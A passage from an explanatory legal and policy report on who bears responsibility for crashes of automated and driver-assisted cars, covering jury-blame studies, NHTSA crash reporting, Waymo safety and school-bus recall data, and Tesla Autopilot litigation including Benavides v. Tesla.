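Some of this conflict comes from different comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that people give the maker 10 percent of the blame in a conventional car, 30 percent in a Level 2 car and 70 percent in a robotaxi. A researcher who compares the three cars will correctly report that people blame makers more as automation increases. Another researcher, looking only at the Level 2 car, might find that people would have given a human co-driver 50 percent of the blame for the mistake, compared with 30 percent for the machine, and will correctly report that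 people blame a machine less than a person for the same mistake.

This explains why Awad and colleagues, who compared a human and a machine sharing one car, got different results from Li and colleagues, who compared different cars. It does not explain why De Freitas and colleagues found that people blame a driverless car that did nothing wrong, while Zhai and colleagues found that they blame passengers who could do nothing. Those two findings are hard to reconcile unless people simply look for anyone who might have prevented the harm. If so, having a human in the driver's seat could help a carmaker considerably at trial, because it gives jurors someone else to blame.

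### From experiments to juries

In the vignette experiments, participants read and judge versions of a short invented story that differ in one detail, so any difference in their answers must come from that detail. The experiments can therefore show the direction of an effect, for instance that people go easier on a machine when a human has also erred, but they cannot predict the percentages of fault that jurors would assign. Awad and colleagues' participants rated each party separately, whereas jurors applying comparative fault have to make the shares add up to 100 percent.

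Jurors may also spend two or three weeks on a case, hear experts dispute the logs, receive instructions on the law and argue with one another before they decide. A vignette presents as fact that the car should have swerved, which the parties in a real case often dispute. Few participants in 2017 had much experience of automated cars, while a jury in 2026 may include people who own one or ride in robotaxis every week.

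A mock-jury study would come closer to a real jury's decision, particularly if it used a shortened trial, real jury instructions and group deliberation, and asked for a verdict in dollars. The jurors would still know that nobody would have to pay. Researchers could test whether evidence on takeover times changes the verdict by playing only some juries expert testimony that the driver had half a second's warning.

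Surveys such as the one in Himeji show what members of a profession expect of themselves. That could matter in a case where the standard of care depends on professional practice, but it is little evidence of how a jury would judge an ordinary driver. Analyses of social media comments, which Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also mention, cover real crashes and large numbers of people. They have found that people blame drivers, driving systems and the publicity around them. But commenters choose to take part, often within hours of a headline, and a court would try to keep people with such firm opinions off the jury.

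## Crash statistics, insurance claims and recalls

Lawyers may also show jurors figures about cars other than the one that crashed. A maker may argue that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, while an injured person may point to dozens of similar crashes. In the United States, most of these figures come from crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, so their value depends on what the companies are required to report.

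### The Standing General Order

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021, mainly to find safety defects. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It applies to the companies on an attached list, which make vehicles with Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems, make the systems themselves, or operate automated fleets. Private owners and drivers don't have to report crashes under the order.

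A company must report a crash on a public road within five days if someone died or went to a hospital, a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing, and companies must file monthly reports on less serious crashes, mostly those with more than $1,000 of property damage. The five days start when the company learns of the crash, even if its only source is a lawsuit or news story it has not verified.

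The order treats a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, or if the driver tried to switch it on. A car travelling at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time. The rule stops companies from leaving out a crash because the system switched off a second before impact, but it also covers crashes in which the driver had been in sole control for 20 seconds. A report therefore shows that the system was in recent use, but finding out whether it contributed to the crash takes further investigation.

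The 2025 amendment raised the reporting thresholds. Robotaxi companies previously had to report almost any contact, even when one car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. For Level 2 cars, towing alone no longer makes a crash reportable. If a driver using Level 2 assistance hits a guardrail and wrecks the car, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to a hospital, the maker need not report it. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not show that the cars had become safer.

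Companies also differ in how much they know about their vehicles' crashes. A robotaxi operator owns its cars and can review their sensor data after any bump, but a carmaker may never hear about a customer's crash. This nearly happened with Ford in San Antonio. The carmaker with the best data connection to its cars may therefore report the most crashes.

### Why counts need mileage

Suppose one maker reports 400 crashes and another reports 50. If the first maker's customers drove 2 billion miles with the system on and the second's drove 100 million, the first has 0.2 crashes per million miles and the second has 0.5. The order does not require companies to report mileage, and among robotaxi operators only Waymo publishes enough of it for a detailed comparison.

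*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the number of automated-vehicle incidents in a public database of AI incidents rose slightly over time, while the number per million miles fell slightly. Neither trend was statistically significant. The rate per mile is also rough, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions but the mileage came only from California.

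Researchers can also go wrong by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo notes on its safety data page that American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, which gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make the robotaxis look much worse than they are.

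Without mileage data, researchers can still compare kinds of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files reports on driverless cars. Its method can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but it can't show whether the fleet crashes less often than they do.

### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

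NHTSA can find a defect without a crash rate by looking for a common cause, and a few dozen similar crashes may be enough. In August 2021 it opened an inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot after cars using the system had hit parked emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the inquiry in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes.

The agency set aside about half of them, for example because another driver had caused the crash or because there was too little data, which left 467. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet pavement. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have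 played a part.

In 59 of the crashes, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more before impact. Most drivers in the experiments on takeover times could have responded within that time, which suggests that these drivers were not watching. But NHTSA concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for a feature that let drivers do so much, so the inattention is evidence against the design as well as the drivers.

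The count of 956 crashes is incomplete because Tesla learned of crashes mainly through its cars' data connection when an airbag or similar device deployed. NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of police-recorded crashes. The figure therefore cannot show how dangerous Autopilot was per mile, or whether it was worse than a rival's system.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, without agreeing that they were defective. A software update made the warnings to inattentive drivers more prominent and suspended the automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. Four months later NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy is adequate. Cars with the update had crashed, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

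NHTSA opened its inquiry into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered roughly 2.4 million cars (Fortune, 2024). In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, a required step before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). By then it had linked nine incidents to the problem.

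The suspected defect is that the system does not detect when sun glare or fog has blinded its cameras, and so does not warn the driver. Tesla has written an update, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* adds that Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes. Escalating the investigation did not establish a defect. But even nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can matter in court if they had the same cause, because someone injured in a later crash could use them to show that Tesla knew of the danger.

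### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its researchers compare Waymo's crashes, taken from federal reports, with police-recorded crashes of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any reported injury, they also raise the human figure, because roughly a third of injury crashes aren't reported to the police.

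On this basis, Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company describes this as 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three and human drivers would have had 58. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on so few crashes. If the human benchmark is exact, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 85 to 99 percent fewer.

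*Rise of the machines* (2026), an independent study from the insurer-funded IIHS, supports the direction of the result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger examined federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then removed those that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control. They judged that a reasonable person would have called the police in only 159 of the remaining 736, based on the written descriptions and ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of those 159, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

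Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer. Waymo cars very rarely ran into the back of another vehicle. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often than human drivers, but the interval for that difference includes zero. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 3 percent higher than human drivers', based on two crashes.

The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions, so only the study's analysis is independent. Almost half of the 64 cars were empty, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in the driving, because there was nobody inside to hurt. The empty cars cannot explain the lower rate for crashes of all severities.

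### Insurance claims

Insurance claims bear more directly on responsibility, because people claim against a driver's liability insurance when they believe that driver owes them money. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles in four cities. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. All four differences were statistically significant.

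Swiss Re did the study with Waymo. An earlier version, covering 3.8 million miles, shares three of its six authors with Waymo's own papers on crash rates. The number of claims also depends on whether people choose to file them. A cyclist may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbor, which would make Waymo look worse, but a company may also settle a complaint privately before it becomes an insurance claim.

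| Comparison | Driverless miles | Outcome | Fewer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which any airbag deployed | 82% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes a reasonable person would report to police | 68% (interval 60 to 75%) |
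| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes with a known injury | 81% (interval 68 to 89%) |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |

### Objections to the comparisons

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept this as a fair picture of how people drive, but say that beating it does not make a fleet "safe." Sober professional drivers would be a harder benchmark to beat. The insurance-pricing paper mentions a 2024 study by Chen and Shladover that included Uber drivers in San Francisco, whose work is much closer to a robotaxi's. Waymo says no public data would allow such a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

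The figures also apply only to the roads where the cars have driven. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo uses only urban roads it has mapped in advance. A good record in Phoenix is weak evidence that the cars are safe on a freeway in snow, and it is no evidence that another company's cars are safe.

Deaths are still too rare to compare, and Waymo does not report them separately. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have about one in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none over that distance is weak evidence that it is safer. Over 271 million miles, they would have about six. A fleet twice as safe would average three, but human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15 percent of the time by chance.

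To match police data, Waymo leaves out of its crash figures any crash in which nothing touched its car, even if the car's behavior may have caused two others to collide. The figures also exclude dangerous driving that hurts no one, so the company's trouble with school buses did not show up in them.

### The school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded 19 violations between August 19 and November 14, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one case, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

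Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", which included school buses. This worked until a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could now calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to get out of its way. Nobody intended this, but every car with the release would do it in the same circumstances. According to the filing, all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

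The first known case happened on September 22. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were illegally passing school buses more often and traced this to the release. On October 30 the company decided to issue an urgent update, which reached every car between November 5 and 17. It filed a recall in December, after its safety board had considered how often human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Waymo reported no collisions and attributed 12 citations to the fault.

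In November, after the 19 recorded violations, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours. Waymo refused, according to Pickford, an official quoted by The Texas Tribune (2026). Pickford said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket but "the Waymos were not learning." If a Waymo car had then hit a child, the refusal might have been strong evidence against the company. Waymo already knew that its cars had repeatedly passed stopped buses, and keeping them away from school buses for a few hours a day would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm. Its best defense would have been that the update had already fixed the problem.

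The violations continued after the update. In December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test. School Transportation News quotes an official as saying two or three more violations occurred afterward. By late January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026).

At least one of the later cases involved a human error. On January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had flagged its uncertainty, so this failure differed from the one behind the recall. If a child had been injured, the child's lawyers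 could have pleaded negligence by the assistant without having to prove a defect, and the company would probably have been liable for that negligence.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed its software update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The agency has kept the total confidential and has not decided whether the remedy failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a vehicle that illegally passes a school bus may not be cited if no camera records it.

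Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses far more often in total than Waymo's cars do. The school district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and Waymo's 19 were less than 0.3 percent of them. Whether that is good depends on Waymo's share of all encounters with stopped buses, which nobody has published. If the share were 1 percent, Waymo's cars would have passed buses illegally about a quarter as often as the average driver, and if it were 0.1 percent, nearly three times as often.

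The comparison has limited bearing on responsibility. The thousands of human violations came from many separate decisions, and no single person could have prevented them all. One company could have prevented the passes that its software release caused, and it eventually updated every car within two weeks. Because the cars share a design, a mistake can be repeated across the whole fleet, but the company can also correct it in every car.

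### From a rate to a verdict

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 80 injury crashes in 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had 400 over the same distance. In 12 of the 80, a robotaxi hit a stationary vehicle with no lights on, like the commuter's car in the earlier example. An engineer testifies that a software change costing $1 million would have prevented 10 of the 12, and that each crash caused $200,000 of harm.

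The risk-utility test compares the design with a reasonable alternative, which here is the same fleet with the change. The company will stress the 320 crashes that its cars avoided, but they would have avoided those with the change as well. The change would have cost $1 million and prevented $2 million of harm. On these figures the design looks unreasonable, even though the fleet has only a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers.

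Now suppose the company shows that the change would also make the cars brake for shadows, causing 15 more rear-end crashes of similar severity. The change would do more harm than good, and the company should win on this point. Crash rates are most useful in this kind of argument, because a single crash can't show how much harm a safer response to it would have caused elsewhere. Whether a design should pass simply because it drives better than a human is a separate legal question.

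Rates can also help prove what caused a crash. If cars passed one stopped bus in every 1,000 under an old software release and four in every 1,000 under a new one, the new release caused about three of every four passes. Without other evidence, there is a 75 percent chance that it caused a particular pass, which meets the civil standard of "more likely than not." Some American courts have accepted similar reasoning that a drug or chemical that more than doubles the risk of a disease probably caused a given case. The calculation assumes that nothing else raised the rate, such as the start of the school year, and the car's log would be better evidence.

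An average is much less useful for deciding who was at fault in one crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The company's 93 percent reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians does not show whether that car was going too fast for a street full of children. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes they examined, but even that share is only a starting point. An insurer that knew nothing else about a collision might reasonably suspect the other driver at first, but should reconsider if the video shows the robotaxi running a red light.

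## Civil judgments against manufacturers and operators

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed one pedestrian and badly injured another. The jurors assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver. *Benavides v. Tesla* was the first verdict against the company over a death involving Autopilot, its older Level 2 system. Tesla had won two earlier trials and settled many other claims. The best-known claims against operators of driverless cars have also ended in settlements.

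The fullest public account of the evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla had asked Judge Beth Bloom to exclude the plaintiffs' experts and to grant summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial. When deciding whether to grant summary judgment, a judge reads disputed evidence in favor of the party opposing the motion. The order therefore shows what a jury could reasonably have believed and does not find that the car was defective.

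### The crash in Key Largo

George McGee had owned his Model S for about three months. On the night of April 25, 2019, he was driving along Card Sound Road, a poorly lit, undivided two-lane road, toward a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. He had switched on Autopilot, which limited the car's cruising speed to 45 mph because the road was not a highway, but he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

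The pedal overrode the speed limit without switching Autopilot off, and the car kept steering. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed a message that the cruise control would not brake. At 62 mph, a car travels more than a mile in that time. McGee received no other alert until the last two seconds.

McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact, without recording a reason. The car was then about 150 feet from the Tahoe, and stopping from 62 mph takes about 160 feet even with instant hard braking. The car hit the Tahoe and pushed it into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously hurt.

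An earlier warning might have prevented this. According to the owner's manual, the forward collision warning monitors up to 525 feet ahead. A warning at that distance would have left McGee about four seconds to start braking hard. That is longer than the 2.7-second average in the takeover experiments, but it is not much time for someone reaching for the floor in the dark.

Autopilot locked a driver out for the rest of the trip after three warnings for inattention. Tesla called this a strikeout. Tesla's logs also recorded 23 strikeouts for McGee in three months, or roughly one on each of his regular 100-mile drives. He had found he could end a lockout by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, he had already had one strikeout, and one more warning chime would have caused another.

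### Which claims reached the jury

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo claimed defective manufacture, defective design, failure to warn, and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and misrepresentation.

On the manufacturing defect claim, nobody had evidence that McGee's car differed from its intended design. The plaintiffs replied that experts had not yet worked out how to classify mistakes in AI software, and asked the judge to leave the question open. She called this argument "specious". Her ruling is consistent with the replay test described earlier, in which a failure suggests a design defect if another copy of the software repeats it. The ruling also means that a plaintiff who blames a network's training will usually have to plead a design defect, and will need an expert to criticize the design.

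The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and Benavides Leon and Angulo had not relied on anything Tesla said about Autopilot. A bystander therefore cannot sue for misrepresentation over an exaggerated advertisement, even if it misled the driver who hit them. A court can still consider the advertisement under the consumer expectations test.

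The failure-to-warn claim was a closer question. Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. Judge Bloom thought this described the danger too broadly. She considered whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious, and thought reasonable people could disagree. McGee had testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car, though he knew that driving safely was his job.

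She cited a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought a car with Autopilot could drive itself. The survey is weak evidence of what an ordinary driver believed, but better evidence that Tesla could have foreseen some drivers making this mistake.

McGee had never read the owner's manual. Under Florida law, that usually defeats a claim that the manual's warnings were inadequate, unless the manufacturer's own choices caused the driver not to read them. The manual was available only electronically, and the plaintiffs' expert Mary Cummings, an engineering professor, said it was hard to navigate. The on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so the judge regarded them as instructions rather than warnings. She left the jury to decide whether Tesla had warned drivers adequately.

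The design claim concerned where Autopilot would work, how it monitored drivers, and its failure to brake or warn. The manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on Card Sound Road. Cadillac already limited its Super Cruise system to suitable roads. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers impose such limits and find better ways to detect driver inattention. Tesla was one of six companies that received the recommendations, and it did not respond.

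Tesla answered that, under J3016, the driver of a Level 2 car decides when to use a feature. It also said that its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped for the side of a parked SUV at that speed in the dark. Tesla's expert had tested cars from Mercedes, Subaru and Volvo. Judge Bloom admitted his nighttime tests but excluded daytime tests at 25 mph because they were too different from the crash.

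### Whether the driver was the only cause

Tesla mainly argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. He had told the police that he looked down for his phone and ran the stop sign. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. They also conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

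Tesla also argued that McGee had overridden the system. This argument was weakened because both sides accepted that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the accelerator by up to 20 percent, and that McGee had not pressed it further. They disagreed about whether the car could still have controlled its speed or braked in an emergency. The Katy driver, by contrast, pressed the pedal all the way down.

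The plaintiffs argued that McGee's carelessness was a foreseeable result of the design. They said he could reach for the floor at 62 mph because the car was steering, and that Tesla knew from its own logs how often he stopped paying attention. The plaintiffs' other expert, the forensic engineer Alan Moore, said each strikeout should have disabled Autopilot for a week. Under that rule, the strikeout earlier in the drive would have switched Autopilot off before McGee reached the junction.

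Tesla objected that a different rule would have changed the timing of the earlier strikeouts, so nobody could know whether a suspension would have applied that day. Judge Bloom found this persuasive but did not think it ruled out Moore's opinion. She reasoned that under the threat of a week's suspension, McGee would either have been more careful or have kept misusing the system and probably lost access to it. Tesla has since introduced weeklong suspensions, which she took to mean that the company thought they affected behavior.

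The judge's reasoning is incomplete, because a generally more careful driver may still drop a phone. But with Autopilot off, McGee would have had to steer, and the car would have begun to drift as soon as he bent down. It is therefore plausible that he would have looked up sooner or left the phone where it was. Plausibility was enough at this stage, because Florida law required the plaintiffs to show that the defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing the injury, not to rule out every other possibility.

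Judge Bloom held that an injury can have several proximate causes and that none of them has to be the main one. McGee's confession established that he was a cause but not that he was the only one, particularly as he had said he expected the car to avoid the collision. A driver's confession therefore does not necessarily end a case against a carmaker.

The ruling would only partly help the van driver in the commuter's crash. The commuter was on a divided highway, where the maker intended the system to work, so the argument about unsuitable roads would not apply. The van driver would have to base the case on weak driver monitoring and the failure to brake for a stationary vehicle, and would want the commuter's record of earlier warnings.

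### How $129 million became $243 million

The jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo's losses at about $70 million, for a total of about $129 million in compensatory damages.

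In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share. Tesla therefore owed 33 percent of $59 million, or $19.5 million, to the estate and 33 percent of $70 million, or $23.1 million, to Angulo. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the same two figures. The remaining $86 million was McGee's share, but he had settled separately and did not have to pay it. As a result, the plaintiffs could not collect the full value of their losses as compensation.

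The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which is more than 80 percent of the judgment. Comparative fault does not reduce punitive damages because they are meant to punish the defendant and deter others.

Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). If the only possible outcomes were a $243 million verdict and a win for Tesla, refusing made financial sense as long as Tesla put its chance of losing below about 25 percent. It may well have put the chance that low, because it had won both of its earlier trials. The calculation leaves out legal costs and the effect of a public defeat on other claims.

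### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the damages. Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective, that McGee was the sole cause and that it had no duty to warn him. It also objected that jurors had heard about Elon Musk's public statements, other crashes that it considered too dissimilar, and the company's handling of the crash data. Judge Bloom denied the motion in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she said that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

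Tesla has appealed (No. 26-10858) to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. As of early December 2026, no oral argument or decision had been reported.

Business groups support Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). According to the brief, the plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking three features: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Few cars had these features in 2019, so the groups argue that ordinary consumers would not have expected them. They add that braking for objects beside the road would make phantom braking more likely. They also say companies will stop introducing safety features if juries punish a company that has introduced one for leaving out others.

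The argument about braking is the strongest of these, because the plaintiffs never identified a 2019 car that would have stopped. The arguments about the other two features are weaker. Florida law judges a design by the "scientific and technical knowledge" available when the company made the product, and a feature that Cadillac was already selling was clearly within the industry's knowledge, even if it was not yet customary. The restriction would also hardly have reduced drivers' safety, since it would only have kept Autopilot off roads where Tesla's own manual told them not to use it.

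Tesla argues that it is entitled to a new trial if any one of the three theories on which the judge instructed the jury is unsupported by the evidence, so it may not have to defeat all three. Plaintiffs' lawyers in later cases may therefore prefer to present only their strongest theory, or to ask for a verdict form on which jurors identify the defect they found.

The plaintiffs answered most of these points before the trial. They said they were demanding a much less deadly car that Tesla could easily have built, not a perfect one. They also argued that a driver's reliance on Autopilot could relieve Tesla of all responsibility only if that reliance were extraordinary or bizarre, and federal investigators had been warning about drivers' reliance on it since 2017.

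The Eleventh Circuit will apply Florida law, which the Florida Supreme Court has final authority to interpret. If the Eleventh Circuit thinks the law is unclear, it can ask the Florida Supreme Court to answer a specific question. That would take longer, but the ruling would bind state judges too.

### Punitive damages after *Banner*

Florida allows punitive damages only if clear and convincing evidence shows intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In cases against carmakers, its courts ask whether the company showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. A jury can find a design defective without finding such disregard.

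In February 2025 a Florida appeals court applied this standard to Autopilot in *Tesla v. Banner*. Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Model 3, with Autopilot on, drove under a truck crossing a highway. The trial judge let his family seek punitive damages. The appeals court reversed that decision, holding that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that the record did not show Tesla knew or should have known that it was likely to kill or seriously injure people. The family could still pursue ordinary compensation.

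Four months later Judge Bloom let the punitive claim in *Benavides* go ahead. She noted that *Banner* came at an early stage, when the family was still asking to add the claim, and that she had more evidence, including the NTSB's warning, other carmakers' ability to restrict their systems and Tesla's own ability to do so. She thought a reasonable jury could conclude that Tesla had disregarded the danger to develop its product and increase its profits.

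The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that supports free enterprise, argues in its brief that the two cases are materially alike. It says punitive damages are unavailable if the manufacturer complied with industry standards, tried to reduce the risks, or was less to blame than someone else, and that all three were true of Tesla. Compliance and attempts to reduce risk are good evidence against recklessness. Relative blame is less convincing, because McGee's distraction is not evidence of how much Tesla knew, and a company could knowingly ignore a danger that causes harm only when a driver is careless.

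Federal courts normally follow a state appeals court on state law unless they have good reason to think the state's highest court would disagree. *Banner* is therefore a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs, and much depends on whether the Eleventh Circuit agrees that their evidence was different.

Even if punitive damages were available, the amount can be challenged. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. Based on the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million, well above the $200 million awarded. Tesla says the multiplier should apply only to its own share of about $42.6 million, which would limit punitive damages to about $128 million. It also cites a pretrial agreement that it says imposes the same cap, according to Electrek (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least apply the three-to-one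 limit, according to the Chinese news report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (凤凰网, 2026).

The U.S. Constitution separately limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that when compensatory damages are substantial, punitive damages of about the same amount may be the most that due process allows. Tesla asks the court to apply that one-to-one ratio and to reduce total compensatory damages to no more than $69 million.

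| Outcome of the appeal | Tesla's share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Same ratio, with total compensation cut to $69 million | $22.8 million | $22.8 million | $45.5 million |
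| No punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | None | None | None |

Refusing the $60 million offer will have saved Tesla money only if the company wins a large reduction on appeal. Cutting the punitive damages to match Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would not be enough by itself.

### Earlier verdicts and settlements

Both trials that Tesla won were in California state courts in 2023. Justine Hsu said that her Model S swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles street while Autopilot was on, and that the airbag broke her jaw. Tesla replied that she had used the system on a city street despite its warnings, and the jury found for the company in April. Jurors told Reuters afterward that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car could not drive itself.

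*Molander v. Tesla* concerned a Model 3 that left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. The crash killed its owner, Micah Lee, and badly hurt two passengers. Their lawyers blamed a fault that made the car steer too sharply and asked for $400 million. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. In October the jury decided by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

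Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang in April 2024, just before their trial was to begin. Huang had died in 2018 when his Model X steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. The NTSB found that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone, and criticized Tesla's monitoring of drivers. Nobody has disclosed what Tesla paid.

| Case | Who was hurt | Crash | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
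| *Hsu* | Driver | Swerved into a curb on a city street | Verdict for Tesla, 2023 |
| *Molander* | Driver and two passengers | Left a highway and hit a tree | Verdict for Tesla, 2023 |
| *Huang* | Driver | Steered into a highway barrier | Confidential settlement, 2024 |
| *Banner* | Driver | Drove under a crossing truck | Appeals court barred punitive damages, 2025 |
| *Benavides* | Two bystanders | Ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV | $243 million judgment, under appeal |
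| *Mendoza* | Driver and passenger | Hit a parked fire truck | Confidential settlement, 2026 |

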